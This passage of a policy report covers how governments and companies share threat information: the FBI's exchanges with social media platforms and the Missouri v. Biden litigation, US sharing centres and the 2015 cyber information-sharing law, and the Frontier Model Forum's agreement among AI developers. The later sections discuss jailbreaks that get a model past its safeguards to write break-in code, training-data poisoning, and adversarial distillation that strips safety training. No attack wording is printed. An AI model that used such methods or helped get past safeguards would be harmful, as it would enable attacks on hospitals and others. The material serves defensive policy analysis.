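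3. The company investigates and decides, under its own terms of service, whether to remove anything.
4. If the company finds connected accounts, it may tell the FBI that it will hand over the details in response to a court order. The Justice Department obtains the order, and the results may give the FBI new leads to share.

Companies therefore received leads without a court order, but the FBI usually needed one to get users' data. In the meetings, companies also described trends they had noticed and sometimes volunteered tips. In autumn 2023, one company told the FBI about several websites and accounts it had linked to a foreign operation.

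An Iranian operation in 2020 shows how the procedure worked. A video threatening American voters appeared online, apparently from the Proud Boys, a far-right group. The FBI learned that Iranians had made it. The same people had also broken into a state's voter website and used the data to send voters threatening messages. The FBI gave technical details of the video to a social media company, which found and removed it. The FBI's director and the director of national intelligence then told the public who was behind the threats. Prosecutors later charged two Iranians, and the Treasury imposed sanctions on them.

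The video was a relatively easy case because the Constitution does not protect the speech of foreigners abroad. But foreign campaigns often repeat what Americans are already saying, so a warning about a campaign can draw attention to lawful posts. FBI officials said they dealt with this by tracking foreign actors rather than opinions. The inspector general found, however, that the FBI had also shared themes and hashtags that it expected foreign actors to use. On 13 October 2020, the FBI sent ten documents to six companies. Seven of the documents covered Iranian actors and included account names and a series of hashtags. A platform that searched for those hashtags could have found Americans using them too.

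Companies did not always act on the FBI's leads. One told the FBI that it had done nothing with a lead, and another removed only some of the accounts the FBI had named because the rest had not broken its rules. All four companies that the inspector general interviewed were broadly satisfied with the exchange, and one had publicly credited the FBI with helping it find Iranian accounts that tried to disrupt discussion of the first presidential debate of 2020. This is good evidence that the leads exposed real foreign operations, though it does not show whether the removals affected voters.

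### The evidence of pressure

Missouri and Louisiana sued dozens of federal officials and agencies in May 2022. Five social media users later joined the suit: three doctors, a healthcare activist and Jim Hoft, who owns a news website. The plaintiffs argued that officials had coerced platforms into removing lawful posts about Covid-19 and elections. EDRi had objected to the EU Internet Forum on similar grounds, but this lawsuit gave critics access to internal messages and sworn testimony. The Missouri Attorney General lists the officials whom the states questioned under oath, including Elvis Chan of the FBI and Brian Scully of CISA.

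The strongest evidence concerned the White House and the pandemic. *State of Missouri v. Biden, No. 23-30445 (5th Cir. 2023)*, the federal appeal court's opinion as reproduced by Justia, quotes many of the emails. When Facebook left up a popular post, a White House official wrote that "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection". Another wrote that the White House was "considering our options on what to do about it". In July 2021 President Biden said that the platforms were "killing people", and within days an official said the White House was reviewing their legal liability. Facebook asked how it could "get back to a good place" and began removing material from people it had earlier said were not breaking its rules.

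The evidence on elections was weaker. The Fifth Circuit found that the FBI had flagged posts by Americans as well as foreigners, including posts that gave the wrong polling hours, and that platforms took down about half of what it flagged. The FBI had clearly influenced what people could post, but the platforms were also making their own decisions, since they left up about half of the flagged posts.

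Hacked material caused more controversy. Shortly before the 2020 election, the FBI warned platforms that Russia might steal and leak documents, and some companies then banned posts of hacked material. A month before the vote, several platforms suppressed a news report about a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, the Democratic candidate's son, because they believed it came from such a Russian operation. The Supreme Court says the FBI warned of a possible operation, but does not say that the FBI asked anyone to remove the laptop report. Even a general warning from the FBI can lead a cautious company to suppress a true story.

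### Persuasion and coercion

The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so a platform may delete a lawful post. An official may try to persuade the platform to do so but may not threaten it. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had told insurance executives in a private meeting that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Midpage (2024), a legal research service, summarises the rule as barring the government from doing indirectly what the law bars it from doing directly.

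It is harder to classify a polite request from an agency with the power to punish. The Fifth Circuit asked four questions, which it took from an earlier appeal ruling in the Vullo case:

- Was the official's tone threatening?
- Did the company see the message as a threat?
- Did the official have authority over the company?
- Did the official refer to bad consequences for refusing?

The court conceded that the FBI's messages were not plainly threatening and did not plainly mention consequences. It still found them coercive, largely because the FBI is a powerful law enforcement agency with ways to force a platform to act, and because platforms had removed posts after its warnings. On this reasoning, almost any police request to take down a post could be unlawful, however carefully worded.

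The Ninth Circuit, another appeals court, had reached the opposite result in *O'Handley v. Weber* (2023). California election officials had flagged tweets, and Twitter removed almost all of them. The judges saw no violation because Twitter was free to refuse and nobody had threatened it. The Ninth Circuit's approach is easier for officials to follow, since they can control what they write but not how powerful their agency is. But it may miss cases where a company complies out of fear and nobody puts that fear in writing.

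The Fifth Circuit also held that officials break the law if they "significantly encourage" a removal by taking an active part in a company's decisions. It found that the FBI had done this too, by getting platforms to change their rules on hacked material. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, notes that there are far fewer precedents on encouragement than on coercion.

### What the courts decided

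On 4 July 2023 a district judge in Louisiana, Terry Doughty, barred seven agencies and offices from "urging, encouraging, pressuring, or inducing in any manner" the removal of protected speech. In September the Fifth Circuit found the ban too broad, limited it to coercion and significant encouragement, and dropped three of the agencies, including CISA. Techdirt's *5th Circuit Continues To 5th Circuit, Issues Yet Another Version* (2023) reports criticism that the judges had given officials no standard for telling lawful contact from unlawful. In October the same judges issued a revised opinion that put CISA back under the ban.

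The Supreme Court suspended the injunction while it considered the case, and reversed the Fifth Circuit 6–3 on 26 June 2024. The majority decided only that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case. To get an order against future conduct, they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict at least one of them because of a particular official's actions. The majority found that platforms had begun removing similar posts before officials contacted them, and had told the White House several times that a post broke no rule. It added that many of Judge Doughty's factual findings appeared to be clearly wrong.

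Only Hoft had a possible claim over the election work of the FBI and CISA. He relied on a tweet that his brother had posted, and Twitter had removed it under a rule against sharing people's intimate pictures without consent. The Supreme Court expressly took no view on whether the Fifth Circuit had described coercion correctly, so the ruling did not clear the officials. The Louisiana Attorney General quotes the three dissenting justices as describing a "far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign".

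### Rules that came too late

The inspector general found that neither the FBI nor the Justice Department had a specific policy on these exchanges until February 2024, about six years after the FBI began them. Officials had relied on the First Amendment and on a general guide to investigations, which did not explain how to share leads with a platform without appearing to demand removals. The new procedure set criteria for what counts as a foreign operation, required supervisors' approval and added standard wording to every message. But it was classified, so users and companies outside the exchange could not read it.

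The inspector general recommended that the department tell the public how the procedure protected free speech and develop a broader strategy. The FBI had regular contact only with companies around San Francisco. It had dealt with fewer than six companies elsewhere, although one platform had warned the bureau that a foreign actor was building up contacts on smaller services.

The Justice Department responded quickly. In August 2024 it published the FBI's procedures for the first time, according to the Associated Press' *Justice Dept. says it's committed to sharing info about foreign election threats*. It also issued principles that provided for meetings with companies across the country. CISA had already stopped switchboarding, and the government told the Supreme Court that it would not resume it for the 2024 election.

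### The task force and the settlement

The FBI's written procedure had been in force for about eleven months when President Trump returned to office in January 2025. On his first day back, he signed an order against "federal censorship". On 5 February his attorney general, Pam Bondi, used one of 14 memos (NBC Connecticut, 2025) to disband the Foreign Influence Task Force, which the FBI had created during Trump's first term. Her stated reasons, as quoted by the Latin Times, were to free resources and to "end risks of further weaponization and abuses of prosecutorial discretion".

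The lawsuit ended in March 2026 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The Free Speech Center at MTSU reports in *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* that the decree covers five platforms. It bars three agencies from threatening them with punishment over protected speech and from directing or vetoing their moderation decisions. The Center calls the ban permanent, but Particle News reports that it lasts ten years and protects only the accounts of the people and states that sued. In May 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced a settlement of a similar suit, *Berenson v. Biden*.

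| Order | Whom it bound | What it forbade | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| District court, July 2023 | White House, Surgeon General, Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), FBI, CISA, State Department, an infectious disease institute | Urging, encouraging, pressuring or inducing removals | The Fifth Circuit narrowed it |
| Fifth Circuit, October 2023 | White House, Surgeon General, CDC, FBI, CISA | Coercing or significantly encouraging removals | The Supreme Court reversed it |
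| Consent decree, March 2026 | Surgeon General, CDC, CISA | Threatening punishment; directing or vetoing moderation decisions | Ended the lawsuit |

The decree does not bind the FBI, and the agencies it does bind may still give platforms "information that the companies are free to use as they wish". The FBI's lead about the Iranian video would meet that standard, as would most of the exchanges that the inspector general describes. A year after disbanding the unit that had done this kind of sharing, the government accepted a settlement that allows it.

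A similar rule, published in 2018, would have given judges and the public a standard for judging the FBI's messages. It could have limited the FBI to identifying foreign accounts, forbidden it to ask for removals and required it to keep a copy of every message. Without such limits, critics could reasonably suspect that the election meetings worked like the White House's emails about vaccines, and the FBI had no public document to show otherwise. Written limits might not have been enough, since Bondi disbanded the task force a year after the FBI adopted some. But the FBI had created the task force by its own decision, so a new attorney general could close it without asking Congress.

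## US cyber threat sharing centres and the plan for one on AI

American companies can warn each other about cyberattacks through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), permanent member bodies where an industry pools news of threats. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share such news, whereas the FBI started its election meetings without a specific law or written policy. Congress has let the Act lapse twice, and it expires again on 11 December 2026. The government has planned an ISAC for AI since July 2025 but has not announced its opening.

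### How a sharing centre works

An ISAC is a hub where the owners and operators of one kind of infrastructure, such as water, finance or healthcare, exchange data on threats, as Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* explains. Suppose the group in the hospital case does break into a hospital, and the hospital belongs to Health-ISAC, the health sector's centre. The warning would typically travel like this:

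1. The hospital's security staff send the centre a copy of the malicious program and the internet address it contacts.
2. Analysts at the centre check whether other members have seen the same things, and work out what to block.
3. The analysts remove the hospital's name and send all members an alert, usually with a Traffic Light Protocol label.
4. The centre can also warn other industries' centres, through the National Council of ISACs, and the government.

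The centres' paid analysts do work that the Conficker volunteers had to fit into nights and weekends. They also let a member warn its competitors without telling them it was the victim. But the alert would not reach the developer whose model wrote the code unless that developer belonged to one of the centres.

The government also shares information with the centres. Some of it is classified, which made the FBI's early offers to social media companies useless because few of their employees had clearance. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has reduced this problem in cybersecurity. In 2024 its cybersecurity agency, CISA, had 1,991 active clearances for people in the private sector, according to the DHS inspector general's report *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

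### What the 2015 Act protects

Several members of the Conficker Working Group had worried that antitrust law might apply to their cooperation. Congress addressed this worry and three others in the 2015 Act. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) and on a 2026 publication by CNAS, a Washington think tank. The last column assumes that the Act covers the developer's warning.

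| Protection | What the Act does | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Shields a company from lawsuits over the sharing itself | An account holder could not win damages because the developer shared the account's details |
| Antitrust | Lets competitors exchange threat information | The warning to the rival would not count as collusion |
| Public records | Exempts the information from federal and state disclosure laws | A journalist could not obtain the warning from CISA |
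| Regulatory use | Stops regulators from using the information against the company that shared it | An official could not cite the warning as evidence of poor safeguards |

This kind of promise is a safe harbour, which protects the company only if it shares in the way the law sets out. The company must first remove personal information that is not directly related to the threat. The protection against lawsuits is strongest when the company uses the channels DHS has designated. It does not cover lawsuits over the break-in itself, so a hospital that lost patients' records could still be sued.

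The third protection fills a gap in the Traffic Light Protocol, whose labels cannot override freedom-of-information law. The fourth addresses a fear that Wei and Heim found in several industries, that officials will punish candour.

Whether the Act covers AI is less certain, because it protects information about threats to computer systems and does not mention AI. The card issuer and the account details in the hospital case resemble ordinary cyber threat information. The wording that gets past the model's safeguards is harder to classify, because nobody has broken into the developer's system. A lawyer could argue that the wording is part of a threat to the hospitals' systems, but a cautious company might not want to test that argument in court.

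Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence, takes a similar view in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need but would "absolutely" benefit from an update. His example is distillation attacks, in which somebody uses a model's answers to train a copy of it. Experts consulted by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, went further and named uncertainty over liability as a main reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

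In 2022, Congress added a law requiring certain critical infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents and ransom payments. The Congressional Research Service describes it as working in tandem with the earlier law on information sharing. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the detailed reporting rule, and the White House has been reviewing the draft since 1 October 2026.

### Two lapses and a third deadline

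Congress wrote the 2015 Act to last ten years. It expired on 30 September 2025, and its protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November. The bill that ended a government shutdown then revived them until 30 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?*. They lapsed again from 31 January to 3 February. The next extension ran to 30 September 2026 and applied retroactively from the original expiry, according to Brown's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Companies that had kept sharing during the gaps therefore regained their protection, but could not have counted on it at the time. A stopgap funding bill has since moved the deadline to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

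The dispute over the FBI's contacts with social media companies has helped block a longer renewal. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, will support one only if Congress also bars officials from pressing platforms to restrict speech. He told Roll Call that his amendment would outlaw "sending the FBI to Twitter headquarters". The amendment would reach further than the consent decree of March 2026, which doesn't bind the FBI. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Paul of confusing the 2015 Act, often called CISA 2015, with CISA the agency. The Trump administration's cyber officials want a renewal without conditions.

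Thirty-five business groups asked Congress on 1 November 2026 to renew the Act for ten years through the annual defence bill. Only the House version of the bill includes the renewal, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). The groups argued that AI lets attackers exploit a weakness almost as soon as they find it, so defenders need legal certainty to share information quickly.

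The lapses give some evidence of how much the protection matters. When the Act first expired, the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) warned that sharing "may be chilled". Daniel (2025), in *The Case for Reauthorizing CISA 2015*, had already written that failing to renew it would deal "a considerable blow" to cybersecurity. A year later, Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, although the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. His assessment carries some weight because he had campaigned for renewal and had reason to stress any damage. But the lapses were short, and most companies that already shared had contracts and habits in place.

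### How much companies shared

There are no public figures on how much ISAC members share with each other, but auditors have measured sharing through a government programme, Automated Indicator Sharing, which CISA created in 2016 to carry out the Act. Participants sign an agreement and connect a server, which automatically receives indicators, such as the address of a malicious website, in real time. They can also send their own indicators.

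The inspector general's 2025 report gives these figures, which come from CISA's data:

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total | Indicators and defensive measures shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | 104 | not given |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9.9 |
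| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10.3 |

Participation fell by 65 per cent from 2020 to 2024, while all four legal protections were in force. The Act may have been necessary for some companies to share, but it wasn't enough to keep them in this programme. The inspector general blamed CISA for doing too little to recruit participants. An earlier review had found participation at its lowest since 2017, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues*.

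The volume of indicators depended on very few contributors. It fell sharply in 2022 because one federal body that had supplied about 9 million stopped taking part. It recovered in 2024 mainly because one cybersecurity company joined that March and added more than 4 million indicators to each of two collections. Without that company, the 2024 total would have been just over 2 million.

More indicators don't necessarily mean better warnings. DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA had made limited progress on quality in 2019 and 2020, when participation was rising. For the 2025 report, the inspector general asked 135 participants for their views, but only ten replied, all private organisations. Those interviewed found the programme useful, but people who had stopped using it were probably less likely to answer.

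The participant count understates the programme's reach, because an ISAC counts as one participant and may pass indicators on to all its members. Some companies may also have moved to private services. The figures therefore show a decline in one government channel rather than in all sharing. That channel costs about $1 million a month to run.

### The council that DHS closed and replaced

Companies also need to discuss matters that do not fit into a data feed, such as which weaknesses worry them most. From 2006 they could do so with government officials through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). DHS exempted the council from the federal law that normally requires advisory committees to meet in public. DHS ended CIPAC in March 2025.

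Its successor, which CISA set up in mid-2026, is the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). Edwards (2026), in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*, describes four types of council:

- Sector councils bring together operators and officials from one recognised sector, such as energy.
- Cross-sector councils deal with threats that affect several sectors.
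- Industry councils serve industries that do not fit the usual sectors. AI developers might belong here.
- Regional councils deal with local risks.

The new framework has an initial term of two years, which the homeland security secretary may extend. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official and later its acting director, said in February 2026 that CIPAC had never explicitly focused on cybersecurity. He wanted the replacement to include operators who had no clear place in CIPAC.

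But ANCHOR-CI omits the liability protection that companies had valued most in CIPAC, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said that industry leaders had relied on CIPAC's protections to speak candidly about vulnerabilities, and that the government must deal with the legal risks that keep companies from discussing sensitive incidents. The 2015 Act does not fully replace CIPAC's protections, since a general discussion of a company's weaknesses may not count as threat information.

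DHS does not appear to have responded publicly to Weiss. In the launch statements that Edwards quotes, Andersen and the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, praised the framework for improving collaboration but did not mention liability. Weiss represents an industry that would benefit from legal protection. No public record shows whether companies have said less in the new councils than in CIPAC.

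### A playbook for AI security incidents

CISA first set out a procedure for sharing AI security information in January 2025, in a playbook for its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a group in which the agency plans with companies and foreign partners. According to CISA, the voluntary playbook guides partners on sharing information about vulnerabilities in AI systems and cybersecurity incidents that involve them. It also explains which legal protections apply and what CISA will do with a report. CISA urged companies to build the procedure into their own incident response plans.

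If somebody stole a model's weights or found a flaw in the software that runs it, the developer would know from the playbook whom to contact. The hospital case is less clear, because nobody attacked the developer's own system. The playbook is meant to make AI systems more resilient, so a company could reasonably conclude that it didn't cover ordinary misuse. It also predates the federal guidance of October 2026 on AI agents that exceed their operators' limits. The playbook can only describe existing legal protections, so it becomes weaker whenever the 2015 Act lapses.

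### The planned centre for AI

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to share information on threats to AI security "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors". The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's national cyber director. Cybersecurity Dive notes that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector.

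On 3 February 2026 Andersen described the project as an "ongoing policy dialogue". A draft memo with several options was circulating within the government, and he knew of no launch date. He said officials did not want to duplicate private bodies' existing work or leave the industry feeling that it needed a parallel group of its own.

A private body launched under the name AI-ISAC in October 2025. It is separate from the centre that the Action Plan calls on DHS to create. By early December 2026 the government had not announced that that centre was open.

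Meanwhile, the White House announced another channel in July 2026, saying it would bring AI developers and providers of essential services together to share information on cybersecurity vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published that November, reports that several experts still regarded insufficient data sharing as a key challenge, and lists better sharing of threat information among 16 options for policymakers.

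### Existing centres or a new one?

In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, the IT-ISAC, the centre for information technology companies, argues against creating a new body. It regards AI as one of many tools that attackers use, and points out that there is no separate ISAC for phishing or any other method. The existing centres already discuss AI threats and know how their sectors work. The government can already send them any intelligence it has on such threats.

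The last point is persuasive, since a new organisation would not by itself make officials share more. But the IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, because a new centre could compete with it for members and attention. Its argument also mainly concerns criminals who use AI against ordinary companies, and covers little of what developers see when people misuse their models or attack the models themselves.

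Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, make the opposite complaint about the Action Plan. They read it as a plan for infrastructure operators that use AI, which would leave out the companies that build the most advanced models. But Cybersecurity Dive expected the centre to help AI companies exchange information. The plan's wording does not settle whether AI developers would be included, and the government has not published a membership list.

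Banerjee and Aarne propose a centre whose members would include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, as well as operators of large data centres and agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency. The agencies would tell companies who was behind an attack, which unpatched flaws threatened their systems and which operations were under way. The companies would report incidents, new attack methods and early signs of a coordinated campaign.

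Banerjee and Aarne are particularly concerned about data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training material. They warn that existing antitrust protections may not cover sharing information about such attacks, and want DHS to create a safe harbour for it. The Frontier Model Forum has its own antitrust arrangements but cannot grant legal immunity. DHS probably can't either without Congress, which has struggled to renew even the existing protections.

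The hospital case suggests that the two proposals could complement each other. Hospitals need to know which program and which internet addresses to block, and Health-ISAC can tell them. Only a small group of developers needs the wording that defeats the model's safeguards, and that wording becomes more dangerous as more people see it. The group could work inside the IT-ISAC or a new centre, as long as it had a reliable way to pass the rest of the warning to the hospitals.

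Another proposal would give developers a recognised place of their own by treating AI as critical infrastructure. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that urges the government to do this, with CISA as the lead agency. So far, at least one developer has worked with an existing centre mainly as a supplier. In September 2026, OpenAI and the Center for Internet Security announced a pilot in which state and local governments and their ISAC will use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses in their systems. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) does not describe any exchange of information about misuse of OpenAI's models.

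Adding channels may not improve warnings. In 2023 GAO questioned whether the mix of central and sector-specific sharing was the best one, and criticised the government for not planning to assess whether to retire any existing methods. CISA, which would have to connect the channels, has lost capacity. Daniel told Roll Call that it was sending fewer alerts, which he attributed to cuts in staff and money. In November 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was absent from public discussions of the task force. Experts told Geller that without the agency, the task force could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals.

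## The Frontier Model Forum: sharing among AI developers

Six AI developers already had a private channel while the US government was still planning its centre for AI threats. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to warn each other about flaws in their most advanced models, attacks on those models and dangerous new capabilities. In the hospital case, the developer would most likely use this channel to warn its rival.

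The Forum is a small non-profit run by its members. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives its revenue as $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The board has one employee from each member company, and most of them work on policy or governance. The report lists no outside board members and no equivalent of the committee through which governments advise GIFCT. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a track record on safety and intends to contribute. A small start-up would probably fail the first test.

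The founders asked the Forum to set up secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI risks. Reaching an agreement among the companies alone took twenty months. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum spent a year working with members' experts and lawyers on what to share and which legal protections they needed. During that year, it tried the simpler step of notifying researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model past its safeguards) and OpenAI published reports on misuse.

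### What members may share

The agreement covers three kinds of information. The Forum has published summaries of it but apparently not the text, so the last column is an interpretation.

| Kind | What it covers | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that weaken a model's safety, security or intended working, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data | The wording that gets past the safeguards |
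| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including who is behind them and technical traces they leave | Probably the forty accounts and the card issuer |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks or acting without human control | A discovery that the model can break into a hospital network unaided |

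The Forum says it deliberately kept this scope narrow, to cover major risks to national security and public safety. It argues that a short list brings together the specialists who can fix a problem and spares them irrelevant messages. But the agreement would probably not cover someone who uses a chatbot to plan a shooting, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker allegedly did. Such a person may not have found a flaw in the model or attacked it, and the model needs no unusual ability to help them. After an attack, GIFCT's members can at least compare what they know about the attacker.

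### One jailbreak report under the agreement

Suppose the developer in the hospital case sends the wording to the other five members. The Frontier Model Forum's brief of May 2026 lists nine permitted uses, all limited to safety and security.

| Permitted use | What the rival could do with the report |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Build a profile of the group and the signs that give it away |
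| Safe development of models | Generate similar requests and train its own model to refuse them |
| Incident response | Plan what to do if the wording works on its model |
| Model evaluations | Add the wording to the safety tests for its next model |
| Safeguards | Adjust the filters that screen requests and answers |
| Safety research | Study why wording of this kind works |
| Safety guidance | Revise its internal rules on requests for break-in code |
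| Monitoring and detection | Search for accounts that behave in the same way |
| Vulnerability assessments | Check its own systems for the same weakness |

Because the list of permitted uses is closed, the rival may not use the report to improve its model's general programming ability, to tell the developer's customers that the model they bought is easy to fool, or to warn a hospital. In effect, the report is shared under something like the Traffic Light Protocol's AMBER+STRICT label, which keeps information inside the receiving organisation. The developer owns the information, so it can still warn the hospital. But if the rival later caught the same group preparing an attack, it might need the developer's permission to show the hospital the original report.

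These limits are easier to respect for a jailbreak than for a capability of concern. If one company tells the others that a change in training made its model much better at finding software flaws, their engineers cannot forget this when they design their next model. The Forum does not describe how it would detect a forbidden use or what would happen to the member responsible. Members therefore have a reason to withhold commercially valuable discoveries, including some of those that matter most for safety.

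### The antitrust problem

The Forum says that its legal and technical arrangements keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it does not explain how.

Antitrust law is a serious concern because the members sell competing products and include most of the leading American developers. Competitors are allowed to talk to each other, but if they exchange details of prices, customers or product plans, they can use them to avoid competing. If they agree to refuse somebody's business, that can be an illegal boycott. In the hospital case, the rival would be safer if it received the account details and decided alone whether to block the group than if all six members agreed on a common list of banned customers. GIFCT relies on the same distinction to answer critics who call it a cartel. The Forum's closed list of uses probably also helps, because a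 member could cite it in court as evidence of what the exchange was for.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers some antitrust protection, but it is unclear how much of a jailbreak report it covers. The Conficker volunteers had similar worries but cooperated without a contract. They had few secrets to share, whereas AI developers would be sharing information about their own products and users, which may explain why the developers wanted a year of legal work first.

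### A first year without figures

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had "successfully shared" all three kinds of information, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to prepare guidance on how models should answer "dual-use" prompts and data for testing their answers. These prompts are questions about biology or computer security that either a researcher or an attacker might ask. The May 2026 brief repeats that the results are promising but gives no new examples.

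Neither document states how many reports members exchanged, how many companies sent them, how long a warning took to arrive or which safeguards anyone changed as a result. The annual report omits this information too, although it states how much money the Forum's research fund gave away and to how many recipients. Secrecy doesn't fully explain these omissions, because the Forum could publish a yearly count of jailbreak reports without revealing any jailbreak. GIFCT publishes the number of hashes its members add and a dated list of emergencies.

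A later project would make such figures more meaningful. In late 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* opened for public comment until 21 December. It scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how much ability the attacker gains
- how wide a range of tasks the jailbreak unlocks
- how easy it is to use
- how easy it is to discover

The framework would rank a jailbreak that produces one useless paragraph far below one that reliably yields working attack code. Without a common scale, one company might ignore a report that another treats as urgent. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores. The announcement quotes executives from five of the members praising the framework, but no one from Meta.

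### What outsiders could find out

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, examined the agreement in late 2025 as part of a comparison of AI companies and concluded that "details on implementation and use are unclear". The Forum's first progress report, published a few months later, would have done little to change this conclusion. The Institute also found no public evidence that xAI, which does not belong to the Forum, systematically shared information about incidents or model failures with other companies.

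Some members already publish a good deal about misuse. The Institute lists eight public reports by OpenAI, from February 2024 to October 2025, on covert influence campaigns, hackers and other misuse that OpenAI had disrupted. Any developer, large or small, can read these reports, so the private channel is useful mainly for what they leave out, such as the exact wording of a jailbreak or the details of an account.

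A more systematic assessment concerns an earlier promise. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, one of which was to share information about AI risks with each other and with governments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether they had kept them. The study proceeded as follows:

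1. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own words.
2. They collected what each company had published about itself up to the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports.
3. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

Four of the questions were about information sharing. All 16 companies belonged to a forum or mechanism for it, because all had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only seven (43.8 per cent) got credit for belonging to a forum that actually shared information about risks, largely the Frontier Model Forum. Nine (56.3 per cent) showed evidence of sharing with other companies. Two (12.5 per cent), OpenAI and Anthropic, showed evidence of sharing with a government, through agreements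 that gave the institute access to their models.

The Forum's six members also had the six highest scores across all 30 questions, averaging 74.4 per cent against 40.7 per cent for the other ten companies. This doesn't show that the Forum improved their behaviour, because it admits only companies with a record of safety work, which might have scored well anyway, and because large developers publish more for researchers to find. A company that shared a great deal in secret would have scored zero. The study also ends three months before the members signed their agreement, so it doesn't measure the agreement's effect.

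The study shows that belonging to a forum proves little about whether information about risks is shared. Every company could point to a forum, but for more than half of the companies, Wang and colleagues found no sign that the forum passed on any such information. They recommend that companies making such promises publish a report on what they did, for example six months later. The Forum's members could do the same for their agreement.

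### Copying a rival's model

The most specific report of members using the channel concerns protecting their models from imitation. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation" by Chinese competitors. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, describes the same news as an announcement by the companies. The Forum's own brief on information sharing, published five weeks later, does not mention distillation.

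Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the answers of a stronger one, the "teacher". Developers do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 brief, *Adversarial Distillation*, calls it adversarial when somebody does it covertly to another company's model, often in breach of the terms of use. The brief warns that the student may pick up the teacher's skill at writing and running code but little or none of its safety training. If the copier then releases the student openly, anyone can use it for attacks, and no company can close the attackers' accounts.

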